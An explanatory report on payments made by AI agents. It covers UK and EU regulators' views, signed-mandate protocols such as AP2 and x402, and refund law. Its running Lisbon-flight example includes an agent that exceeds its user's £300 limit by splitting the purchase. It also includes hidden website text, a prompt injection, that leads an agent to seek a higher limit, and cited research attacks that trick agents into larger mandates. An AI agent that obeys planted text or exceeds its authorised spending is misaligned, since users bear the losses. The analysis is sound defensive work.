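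Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value and high-risk payments, and "kill switches" that can interrupt agents before a payment becomes final. But a recipient may run short of cash while a payment waits for approval, and an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could use it to stop legitimate payments. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore prefer several switches in different parts of the system, which would slow or limit payments before stopping them. They also accept that people may be unable to react in time if many payments go wrong together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank conference that relying on a person to check every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

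### How much agentic payment activity exists

In April, Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption as early and limited, and listed several projects by large companies. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and Google launched a standard in January that let them buy from retailers such as Etsy and Wayfair without leaving its AI services. Amazon's "Buy for Me" completed purchases on other companies' websites. Visa and Mastercard were working on ways to distinguish genuine agents from malicious bots. These projects show that companies wanted to offer agentic payments, but Davidovic and Tourpe gave no figure for how many such payments people made.

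By July, OpenAI had withdrawn its pilot and transactions on x402 had fallen materially, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). x402 is a standard that lets software pay for online services automatically, often in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The law firm's briefing says that incentives, rather than real demand, may have produced the early volumes. Transaction counts are a particularly weak measure of demand here, because anyone offered an incentive can have a program make thousands of tiny payments.

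Banks can also keep agents out. In October Royal Bank of Canada blocked other companies' personal AI agents from its online banking because of the risk of fraud, as PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reported. The block protects customers whose agents have been hijacked, but it also stops customers from using agents that work well.

The best figures on agents in British finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. According to Business Quarter, 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. The share was 46% for agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% for agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% for agents with broad autonomy. These percentages count firms that use agents for any purpose,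 so they don't measure how many payments agents make. They also exclude agents that consumers use to shop.

In November the FCA observed that financial firms were moving from experiments to deployment (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Agentic payments had therefore gone beyond pilots by the end of 2026, but there was no good evidence that their volume was large enough to affect a payment system.

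### The Bank of England's open questions

The FPC took up the subject before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but it asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. The committee thought a firm deciding whether to use agents would consider its own costs and benefits and might ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud. It also thought adoption could accelerate suddenly once the technology improved enough to change firms' calculations.

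In May, Munday's post on the Bank's staff blog, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, described the responsibility as shared. Developers have to build systems that comply with the law, while regulators and payment system operators have to work out how existing rules apply and where they need new ones.

In July the Bank of England listed the issues that agentic payments raise, citing the IMF note on the tension between varying AI outputs and payment systems that need certain results. Applied to the flight, its main questions are:

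- **Authorisation.** Did the user consent to the £480 payment by giving the agent the task?
- **Traceability.** Can the bank follow the payment back to a particular agent, user and instruction?
- **Fraud detection.** Can the bank tell a hijacked agent from one that is working properly?
- **Liability.** Who is legally responsible for the extra £180?
- **Liquidity.** Who provides the cash if thousands of such payments fail, or if customers dispute or reverse them?

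The Bank considered these dangers less immediate than cyber attacks, and some of them more speculative. Its staff were studying agentic payments and agentic trading in more depth.

Business Quarter reports that in November the FPC still regarded accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved. Firms would have to establish which system had started a payment, whom it represented and what authority it had. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Albu reports that the FCA's November guidance mainly covered agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Some of these products may need a licence from the day they launch.

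### Do spending limits already solve the problem?

A sceptic could object that most of this is familiar. People already authorise standing orders and subscriptions in advance, and companies give employees cards with spending limits. A bank could give the agent a single-use card number limited to air travel and to £300. This would block the £480 payment in variants A and B, and in variant C unless the thief could obtain a new card number.

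Much of the technology already exists. Davidovic and Tourpe describe services that let an agent pay with a customer's saved card without seeing the card details, and digital wallets that limit how much an agent spends, how often and with whom.

However, a limit controls only how much the agent spends, not whether it buys what the user wants. If the agent had bought a £290 ticket for the wrong weekend, it would have stayed within every restriction on the card. Standing orders avoid most such mistakes because they leave little to choose, but an agent is useful largely because it chooses for the user. A user who restricted it to one airline would lose much of the benefit of searching for a cheap flight. Limits on individual users also do little to stop savers' agents from all moving deposits in the same hour.

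The sceptic is right that the most urgent protection for consumers is a spending limit enforced by the bank. It is cheap, does not depend on the agent's judgement and would reduce losses from both mistakes and fraud. Banks can offer one without waiting for new standards. But it would not settle a dispute over the £290 ticket, because the bank would know the maximum price but not which weekend the user had asked for.

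## Technical proposals for proving what an agent was allowed to pay

Several technology and payment companies want to use signed mandates as evidence of what a customer allowed an agent to buy or pay. These cryptographically signed records would cover more than a maximum price. Google announced one of the most fully documented designs, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes after the user has left.

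### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

AP2 relies on standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature shows which key signed a document and whether the document has changed since. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one character produces a different code.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works as follows:

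1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom. The payment mandate limits the amount and who may receive it.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows both drafts to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
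3. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs the final checkout, which lists the items and the price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this particular purchase and signs them with its own key. Each contains the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, and a second hash that ties it to the open mandate the user approved.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The credential provider checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
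6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks them and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The hash of the checkout binds the mandates to the transaction. If the merchant raises the price from £290 to £310 after signing, the new checkout has a different hash and neither closed mandate matches it. For the same reason, a thief who copies a payment mandate cannot attach it to another basket.

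If the user is present, they see the finished basket and its price and approve the closed mandates directly. A merchant that cannot tell whether a purchase meets the conditions in an open mandate can also send the agent back to get this approval.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection cannot be prevented and treats every language model as a potential attacker. Conventional software therefore has to do all the checking, even when a merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

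### What each party can prove afterwards

With these records, a merchant can prove that the agent was allowed to buy the items in the basket. The credential provider and the payment processor can prove that the payment stayed within the approved limits and belonged to that checkout. A user who paid more than the limit can show that someone failed to enforce it. In a dispute, the matching hashes let an investigator link the two sets of records.

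How much a mandate proves about the user depends on who signed it. AP2 allows the user to sign with a digital credential from an issuer that merchants and banks trust. It also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after its app has asked the user for approval. The second arrangement is easier to set up, but the signature proves only that the company recorded an approval, which is weak evidence when the user's complaint is against that company.

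Mandates also leave out the user's original words and the web pages the agent read, so they can show that a payment broke a limit but not why the agent attempted it. AP2 has no rules on how long companies must keep mandates or how a bank can obtain them. The merchant and the agent may both be able to supply the checkout mandate, but a user would probably have to ask one of the companies in the dispute for a copy.

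### The Lisbon flight with a signed limit of £300

If the user who wanted a return flight to Lisbon had signed an open payment mandate with a maximum of £300, the credential provider would refuse the agent's request for £480 because it exceeds that maximum. It would refuse whether the agent had misread the limit (variant A), followed hidden text on a website (variant B) or obeyed a thief logged in as the user (variant C). But this protection can fail in a different way in each variant.

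In variant A, the agent might buy the two £240 legs separately. Neither payment would break the £300 limit on its own. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. Credential providers may refuse a second payment, but AP2 does not require them to. A provider that keeps a running total would catch the second leg.

The hidden text in variant B cannot change a figure that the user has already signed, but it could still cause the agent to request a new mandate with a £500 maximum. The trusted surface would show the user this new maximum, and the user would have to notice it.

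The thief in variant C also needs a new mandate to spend £480. The thief can't sign one if signing requires the user's fingerprint, but can approve a higher limit if the agent provider's app accepts the stolen login alone. The existing mandate might also let the thief buy a £290 ticket in another name.

A £290 ticket for the wrong weekend passes every check, since the price is below the maximum, the seller is permitted and the signatures are valid. AP2 lets a mandate list acceptable products, so a user who had already chosen a flight could rule out all others. But a user who wants the agent to search for a cheap flight cannot list it in advance.

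Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, for example on travel dates. A merchant or bank that does not recognise a limit must treat the purchase as breaking it, so a new limit is useful only after many companies have adopted it. The user would also have to think of every condition that matters, such as the airport and baggage allowance.

The same problem affects every kind of purchase. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) points out that an agent with valid authorisation can pay an honest seller, receive exactly what it ordered, and still harm the user by ordering the wrong thing. The paper separates six questions: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether that fulfilled the task, what caused any failure, how large the loss was and who should pay. A mandate shows whether the agent had permission and helps establish what it did.

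The proposed remedy is a "clearing" step between the work and the final payment. The parties first sign a contract that defines the task and the criteria for success. Several checkers, which can include people, then compare the result with the contract, and the payment stays provisional until they decide. The protocol is meant to guarantee that no significant payment rests on weaker evidence than the contract requires, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. If the agent wrote the wrong weekend into a contract for booking a flight and the user signed it, the checkers would approve a flight for that weekend.

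### Proof of identity and proof of consent

An online shop needs to know which agent it is dealing with and whether the customer agreed to the purchase. It needs separate proof of each, because a well-known agent can order something its user never wanted. AP2 deals mainly with consent. Merchants still have to decide which agents they trust, because an agent they have never encountered can hold a valid mandate.

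Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with identity. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website, which helps the shop distinguish a recognised agent from a malicious bot. This is useful to shops that would otherwise block all automated visitors. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan write that Visa's and Mastercard's systems attest the user's authorisation as well as the agent's identity. However, a signature on a web request provides little evidence of the details the user wanted, such as which weekend.

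*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which replaces the card number with a token that an agent can use only within set limits. Mastercard says these tokens allow controls on individual transactions. A stolen token is therefore less useful than a stolen card number, but the token does not fully record what the user asked for.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to add that record. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, it confirms that a user who is present approved the basket and the purchase. If the user is absent, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for more confirmation. Mastercard designed it to work with AP2 and planned to build it into Agent Pay. The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, is a version 0.1 draft and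 could still change.

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, created the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. It gives agents and shops a common way to put together an order and pass on a payment token. In the original design, the token works only for one seller and up to a maximum amount, but the evidence of consent comes mostly from the records of the companies that ran the checkout.

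A shop could use Visa's system to recognise the agent and AP2 to check the user's consent. Supporting several systems would be expensive for a small shop, and a mandate exists only where both the shop and the agent's platform support it. For example, Google's wider shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), includes AP2 as an optional extension, which under the August 2026 version is active only if both have declared support for it.

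### Research on weaknesses in AP2

Before version 0.2 came out, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) simulated what happens when someone uses a valid mandate twice or presents it to the wrong merchant, in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. A mandate can be reused without a criminal being involved, because agents often repeat a request when they get no answer. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the simulated attacks, while one that also limited each mandate to a single use and checked that it matched the task and merchant stopped all of them. The extended verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second.

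The 0% result was predictable because the simpler verifier did not check for reuse. The more useful finding is that the missing checks take almost no time, so speed is a poor reason for a payment company to omit them. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analysed that version in August. It catalogued 48 threats and rated eight high-risk in at least one system configuration. The high-risk threats include failures to keep different companies' data apart on a shared payment platform. Eight outside experts then scored a sample of the threats, and their scores gave the same severity band as the paper's in 111 of 120 cases.

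The researchers built five demonstrations that together covered all eight. In one, a user wanted a camera for at most $50. Misleading information from the seller and a weakened check inside the agent led the agent to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling. The user approved it, believing the extra $30 was a normal allowance. The seller then charged $80, and every signature on the transaction was valid.

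If the agent read hidden text before the user signed, that text could raise the limit for the Lisbon flight in the same way. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact ceiling and refuse any amount above the user's original figure. That would help more with prices, which software can compare easily, than with a vague request such as "a convenient flight".

No complete AP2 system was open to the public at the time, so the researchers built their own. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible under the conditions they describe, but not how often the attacks would succeed against a real bank, which would also run its own fraud checks.

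### Card payments and stablecoin payments

AP2 works with different payment methods. A user could sign the same mandate for a card payment or an automatic stablecoin payment under x402. The two methods differ greatly in what happens after a mistake.

If the user paid by card, they can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback on the £290 ticket. The request may fail, but there is an established procedure and a company that must respond.

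x402 has no such procedure. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, give the example of an agent that wants data from a weather service. The service replies with a price, such as one cent in a dollar stablecoin. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. A company called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and the service then sends the data. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent needs no account with the service.

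Under x402, no bank or network can reverse a blockchain transfer once it is final, so the user depends on the seller for a refund. This is reasonable for a one-cent purchase, because a dispute would cost far more than the payment. For a £290 flight, it leaves the user much worse off than a card would. Small payments can also add up. A faulty agent that buys the same one-cent answer 50,000 times overnight spends $500, though no single payment is worth disputing.

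Zhang and colleagues argue that cards are poorly suited to frequent small payments because the card network has to authorise each one separately. An agent could sensibly use stablecoins for small, frequent data purchases and a card for a flight.

Sellers also face risks under x402. The blockchain may drop a transfer shortly after recording it, so a seller who delivers immediately may never be paid. Li and colleagues ran more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations and checked their results on four live services. They found ways to obtain a service without paying and to make a buyer pay for nothing. When services delivered before payment was final, up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid even though the facilitator was honest. In a live test, one payment unlocked a service 248 times. The general remedies are to wait for settlement, tie each payment to one purchase, and record the payment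 as used before delivering.

Agents can also choose the wrong seller before any payment begins. In the same study, agents chose one service with a carefully worded description 71.8% of the time. A signed spending limit would cap the loss but would not help the agent choose a better seller.

Other studies suggest that fixing the x402 standard would solve only part of the problem. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) separates flaws in the protocol from flaws in developers' software kits and in the way services set them up. In *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 major facilitators that more than 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers used. That averages about 4,000 sellers per facilitator, so a flaw in one could affect thousands of unrelated businesses. Regulators' concern about banks that share a supplier applies here too, although nothing suggests that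 x402 is yet large enough to threaten the financial system.

### Tracing a payment through a chain of agents

When an agent delegates purchases to other agents, they can together spend more than the user allowed, even if each stays within its own limit. Suppose a user allows a travel-booking agent to spend £300 on a trip. It delegates the flight to a second agent and the hotel to a third, and allows each to spend up to £300. If the second spends £290 and the third £250, the user pays £540. To prevent this, the first agent must divide the £300 between them, or some system must keep a running total and reserve money before either agent pays.

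AP2's designers left delegation between shopping agents out of the current version, so a merchant may receive a valid mandate without being able to tell how many agents shaped the order. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that every step with financial consequences has to stay within what the user allowed, and that knowing the original user authorised something is not enough.

To check this later, an investigator needs a record of each handover. It should identify who gave permission to which agent, for what purpose, up to what amount and until when, and whether the agent could pass the permission on. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record that companies can add to but not alter. The paper comes from ChainIT, which develops such a system, so it is better evidence of what a log could contain than of how well one works. The investigator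 also needs each agent's request, the reply and the final receipt. If the record of one handover is missing, the log may show that the hotel agent acted for the travel agent but not whether the travel agent was allowed to hire it.

No single company is likely to hold all this. Each agent's provider has its own logs, the merchant has the order and the bank has the payment. Some of them may be in different countries or have a reason to delete an embarrassing record. They could exchange hashes of their logs, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents, but a hash cannot restore a deleted log. Aviv and colleagues also warn that the records can list an online marketplace as the seller without identifying the business that set the price or failed to deliver.

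Full traceability would be intrusive because a complete log of one trip could reveal when the user's home will be empty, how much the user was willing to pay and everything the user told the agent. AP2 and Verifiable Intent reduce this exposure by showing each party only what it needs, so the merchant sees the basket and the payment side sees the amount. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reports that no participant sees the full record under Verifiable Intent.

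Hiding the spending limit from the seller protects the user's bargaining position as well as their privacy. A seller who knew about a £300 limit could charge £299 for a £200 ticket. AP2 puts the limit in the payment mandate, which is meant for the payment side, but it allows one company to be both merchant and payment processor.

The same separation makes misconduct harder to spot, because a bank that sees only amounts cannot notice that hundreds of agents have bought tickets for the wrong weekend. Keeping records longer helps users who discover a problem late, but it gives thieves more to steal and may conflict with a user's request to delete personal data. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the signed limits and receipts for as long as a dispute is possible, and to delete conversations and web pages much sooner. Some users who complain late would then be unable to prove what they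 had asked for.

### Who writes the standards

Companies that profit from payments and AI agents wrote all of these proposals. Google created AP2, and more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since handed further work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, released x402.

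These companies know how payments work, and shops need a common format to check agents' mandates. But private networks may also settle who bears losses before legislators have considered the question. AP2 does not assign liability. Its documentation says the protocol supplies evidence to help payment networks establish principles for assigning it, and gives a card network as an example of who might judge a dispute. A network could decide that a valid mandate makes the user responsible for the £290 ticket. If thousands of banks and shops then built their systems around that rule, a legislature would find it harder to choose another.

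The companies' own interests could influence such rules. PayPal wants accountability to rest with "real-world entities such as the user, merchant or the issuer" rather than with the agent. This is sensible, because an agent is software and cannot pay compensation. But PayPal's examples omit the company that provides the agent, which may be at fault when the agent misreads a clear instruction.

Mastercard has responded to worries about private control by publishing the Verifiable Intent specification for anyone to use, including other payment networks. The specification is open to outside contributions and builds on the work of bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. Mastercard says that its approach preserves control for consumers and merchants, and that better records can help retailers avoid or resolve disputes.

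This is a good answer to the fear that one company will lock others out. It is less convincing on liability, because people who can suggest changes to a mandate's format still have no vote on how a card network decides disputes. Networks can revise their rules faster than a legislature can pass a law, which helps while the technology is changing. But they cannot take away a refund that the law guarantees, so their rules will matter most where the law does not say whether a customer who authorised an agent also authorised its mistake.

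## UK and European Union payment law and payments by AI agents

In the UK and the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. It has no such general duty if the customer did authorise the payment, even if the purchase was a mistake. Legislators wrote these rules for people who approve payments themselves, and did not settle whether permission given to an AI agent also covers the agent's errors.

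UK and EU payment laws are similar because the UK based its own on a 2015 EU directive and kept most of those rules after leaving the EU.

### Strong customer authentication

A bank must apply strong customer authentication when a customer logs in to an account online, starts an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that could involve fraud. The customer has to pass two checks, each from a different one of three categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The checks must be independent, meaning that breaking one should not help a thief get past the other.

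Online payments also require "dynamic linking". Under Article 5 of the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment must be specific to both. A thief who intercepts the code for a £300 payment to an airline cannot use it to send £480 to someone else.

These requirements assume that a person is present. An agent cannot provide a fingerprint, and telling it the price does not protect a user who never sees that price. The user could give the agent a password and access to the phone that receives the codes, but an attacker who took over the agent would then have both. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that the current rules do not explicitly provide for authentication started without a human.

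The law firm suggests that the user could pass the checks once, and the agent could then present a token, limited in time and scope, as proof. An unknown amount is easier to fit into the rules than an unknown payee. When the final amount is unknown at the start, the FCA's *Chapter -1 Guidance* ties the authentication to the maximum the payer has agreed to, so a user could authenticate a maximum of £300 for a flight. But the authentication code must also be specific to a payee, and a user who wants the agent to find the cheapest seller does not yet know who that will be.

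Some payments are exempt. The FCA's *Technical standards on strong customer authentication* (2020) set the exemptions for the UK, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets similar ones for the EU. An agent might use four of them:

- **Small payments.** In the EU, online payments of up to €30 are exempt until the customer reaches a limit on their number or total value.
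- **Trusted payees.** A customer can put a seller on a list held by their bank and then pay that seller without authenticating each time.
- **Repeated payments.** After the first payment in a series, later ones of the same amount to the same payee are exempt.
- **Low-risk payments.** Payment firms with low fraud rates can skip the checks for payments they consider low-risk, up to €500 in the EU.

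Only the exemption for low-risk payments would be much help to an agent looking for a cheap flight, because the others cover only very small payments or sellers the user has already chosen. Payment firms decide whether to use this exemption, and they may hesitate. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payment requests as a sign of a hijacked account, and an agent can produce the same pattern in normal use.

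Payments that a seller starts under an earlier agreement, such as subscription charges, also generally need no new authentication check. A shopping platform could use this method by charging a saved card whenever the agent buys something, but these payments would still need consent.

### Consent and refunds under the UK regulations

Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give this consent in the form and by the procedure agreed with their bank. They can withdraw consent to a series at any time, but only for future payments.

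A user can therefore approve several of an agent's payments in advance. The regulations do not specify how precisely the user must describe them. "Pay my electricity bill every month" clearly describes a series, but "buy whatever I need for the trip" may be too vague to establish which payments it covers.

Regulation 72 also requires payers to follow the bank's terms for using a card or other payment instrument, as long as those terms are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. Payers must take all reasonable steps to keep their passwords and other credentials safe, and must report theft or misuse without undue delay. A user who gives an agent their banking password may have deliberately broken the duty to keep it safe.

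If a customer denies having authorised a payment, regulation 75 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, that its records are accurate and that no technical fault affected its service. A record that someone used the customer's card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

Regulation 76 requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

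Under regulation 77 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the bank can charge the customer for up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. The equivalent limit in the EU is €50. Customers bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they broke the duties in regulation 72 deliberately or through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

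However, a customer who has not acted fraudulently bears none of the loss if the bank failed to require strong customer authentication when it should have, or if someone used the payment instrument for a "distance contract". Distance contracts include many online purchases, though some kinds of contract are excluded. An online shopper who carelessly shared a password may still get all the money back.

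### The Lisbon flight when a thief is responsible

Suppose, as before, that a user told an agent to buy a return flight to Lisbon for at most £300 and the agent spent £480. In Variant C, the easiest to resolve, a thief logged in as the user, raised the limit and bought a ticket in another name. The user consented to none of this. Unless the user was fraudulent or grossly negligent, the bank must therefore refund the £480, minus at most £35.

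The result is good for the user but may be unfair to the bank. If the thief got in because the agent's provider accepted a stolen password without a second check, the provider caused the loss. The bank would still have to refund the user first and might need a contract with the provider to recover the money.

### Did the agent exceed its authority?

In variant A, the agent misread the limit as £300 for each leg and bought two legs at £240 each. The user wanted a flight and had asked the agent to pay for it. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), said the first step is to work out whether the agent exceeded the authority its user gave it. That has to be settled before anyone can apply the rules on who bears the loss.

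The user can argue that they consented to at most £300. The bank can reply that regulation 67 refers to a form and procedure agreed with the bank. If the user had agreed that the agent's token would count as consent, and the agent presented a valid token, the bank received what the contract required. The bank never saw the message that the agent misunderstood, so it could not have known about the mistake.

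Both arguments are reasonable, and the regulations do not settle which is correct. Bailey explained in a speech in July that under the general law of agency, a principal is normally responsible for what an agent does within its remit, while an agent that goes beyond its remit becomes responsible itself. This does not help with an AI agent, which is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. Bailey asked whether an AI agent was more like a tool, which would leave the user liable for everything it did.

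Treating the agent as a tool may be too simple, because Regulation 67 requires the payer's consent, and deciding that the agent has no will of its own does not establish what its user agreed to. A card is also a tool, but the law does not hold its owner responsible for that reason alone if a thief uses it.

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. For an agent with a budget of £100 a month, the first stage would establish whether the user gave it that budget, and the second whether each purchase stayed within it. This works well for limits that a computer can check, such as the maximum price in a signed mandate, but less well for mistakes like the £290 ticket for the wrong weekend.

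The size of the refund is also uncertain. The user overspent by £180, but regulation 76 requires refunds of whole payments. If both £240 payments were authorised, the user gets nothing. If only the second was unauthorised, because it took the total over the £300 limit, the refund is £240 and the user has paid for a one-way trip. If neither was authorised, because the user never wanted two separate tickets at that price, the refund is £480, and the user could fly for free unless someone cancelled the tickets.

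Regulation 79 also allows refunds of some payments that the user authorised. It applies to payments started by or through the payee, which can include card purchases. The payer can claim a full refund within eight weeks if they did not agree to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. The bank then has ten business days to pay or to justify a refusal.

If the agent had made a single payment of £480, a user who had agreed only to a maximum of £300 would have a promising claim. The claim is harder to make for two payments of £240, because each is below the maximum. The bank could also argue that the agent agreed to an exact price at the checkout. The claim would then depend on whether the agent's acceptance counts as the user's, which regulation 67 leaves open.

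### Is push-payment fraud a good comparison?

In variant B, the agent read hidden text on a travel website saying that its user had raised the limit to £500. If the user never approved the higher limit, the dispute about consent is the same as in variant A. But if the user approved £500 with a fingerprint at the agent's request, the bank has strong evidence of consent, although the user was deceived into giving it.

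The UK has special rules for a similar problem, authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder whose invoice is due. The victim consented to the transfer, so regulation 76 does not entitle them to a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator therefore requires the sending bank to reimburse consumers in most cases, up to £85,000, according to Freshfields. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rules do not cover card payments, so they would not apply to a flight bought by card.

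Freshfields suggests that regulators might use these rules as a model for fraud involving agents, and warns that banks could face large costs because agents can approve payments quickly. If 10,000 agents each sent £480 to a fraudulent seller overnight, their users' banks would have to reimburse £4.8 million and could recover £2.4 million from the banks that received the payments.

The comparison works fairly well for variant B. In both cases a criminal exploits the way a payment is approved, and the victim can do little on their own to recover the money. Making banks pay also gives them a reason to detect the fraud. Pinsent Masons expects regulators to extend the rules to agents that criminals manipulate through prompt injection or misleading product listings.

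However, splitting the cost between the two banks leaves out the company that provides the agent. A receiving bank that opened an account for a criminal may deserve to pay half, but if the agent was easy to fool, its provider may have been more at fault than either bank. Pinsent Masons raises the possibility of a developer bearing primary responsibility if the weakness was in its software.

The comparison fails for variant A because there was no criminal, and the airline's bank did nothing wrong by accepting money for two genuine tickets. Charging the bank half the cost would not help prevent similar misunderstandings.

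### The UK reform proposals

In June 2026 British officials began to address these problems publicly. The FCA's Nikhil Rathi said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that accountability "must remain clear" when firms use agents. A few days later, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, named the main issues for payments, including how a user could safely consent to several transactions at once and who would bear the loss from mistakes and fraud. She also worried that AI companies and payment systems would each develop their own protocols, so an agent might work with some shops but not others.

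In July, the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a more detailed analysis of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. It drew on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey. About one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make decisions for them. Around 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realised that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

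Mills found that the payments rulebook assumes a human approves payments. Open banking, which lets licensed firms start payments from an account the customer holds with another company, has the same limitation. Customers can limit and withdraw their consent, but they have to click "approve", which does not suit an agent that works for days or weeks. The UK also has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank may not know who operates an agent that sends it a request.

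He recommended that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for identifying agents, defining what users have allowed and establishing who is accountable. He described four ways to do this:

- a protocol that firms would have to follow when building financial agents
- standards developed as part of open finance, which extends the sharing of customer data beyond bank accounts
- common principles agreed with international standard-setters
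- a protocol covering other regulated industries or the whole economy

Mills preferred the second option, because it would cover savings, insurance and loans as well as payments. He acknowledged that open finance might develop more slowly than agents. That is a serious drawback for payments, where companies are already writing their own standards. He also thought the first option could work, either before the second or alongside it.

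The Treasury can change the law itself. Its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, published on 14 July 2026, accepts that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully support agents. In question 15, the Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but it does not propose an answer. Pinsent Masons reports that a separate Treasury plan for AI in finance gave high priority to a "trust framework" for agentic payments. The Treasury wanted industry to lead on standards but was open to legislating.

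Authentication rules will probably change first. The government had already committed to removing them from legislation so that the FCA could write more flexible ones, which could, for example, accept a token that a user approved in advance. An earlier review had found that the detailed standards reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome. But easier authentication without clearer liability would let agents make more payments while leaving their users unsure who would pay for mistakes. The Treasury expects to keep some important consumer rights in legislation, which makes them more stable but slower to update.

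The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters (2026). Liability was still unresolved in November. Mills had also recommended a review, within three to six months, of how general-purpose AI tools affect the boundary of financial regulation. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA would carry out this review, which on that timetable would mean by early January 2027.

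### The EU's new Payment Services Regulation

EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation and a new directive to replace the 2015 one. HM Treasury described the agreement as provisional in its July 2026 consultation. The new rules will apply only after a transition period, so the 2015 directive and the 2018 authentication standards still governed agents' payments at the end of 2026.

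Under the agreement, banks will have to refund customers tricked by criminals posing as the bank. Online platforms that don't remove fraudulent content after someone reports it will have to compensate banks that refunded the victims.

The refund for impersonation would not help in variant A, where nobody deceived anyone. It would help in variant B only if the hidden text had posed as the user's bank and the courts treated deceiving the agent as deceiving the customer. The rule on platforms fits variant B better, because it places some of the loss on a company that could have removed the text. But people cannot see the text, so probably nobody would have reported it.

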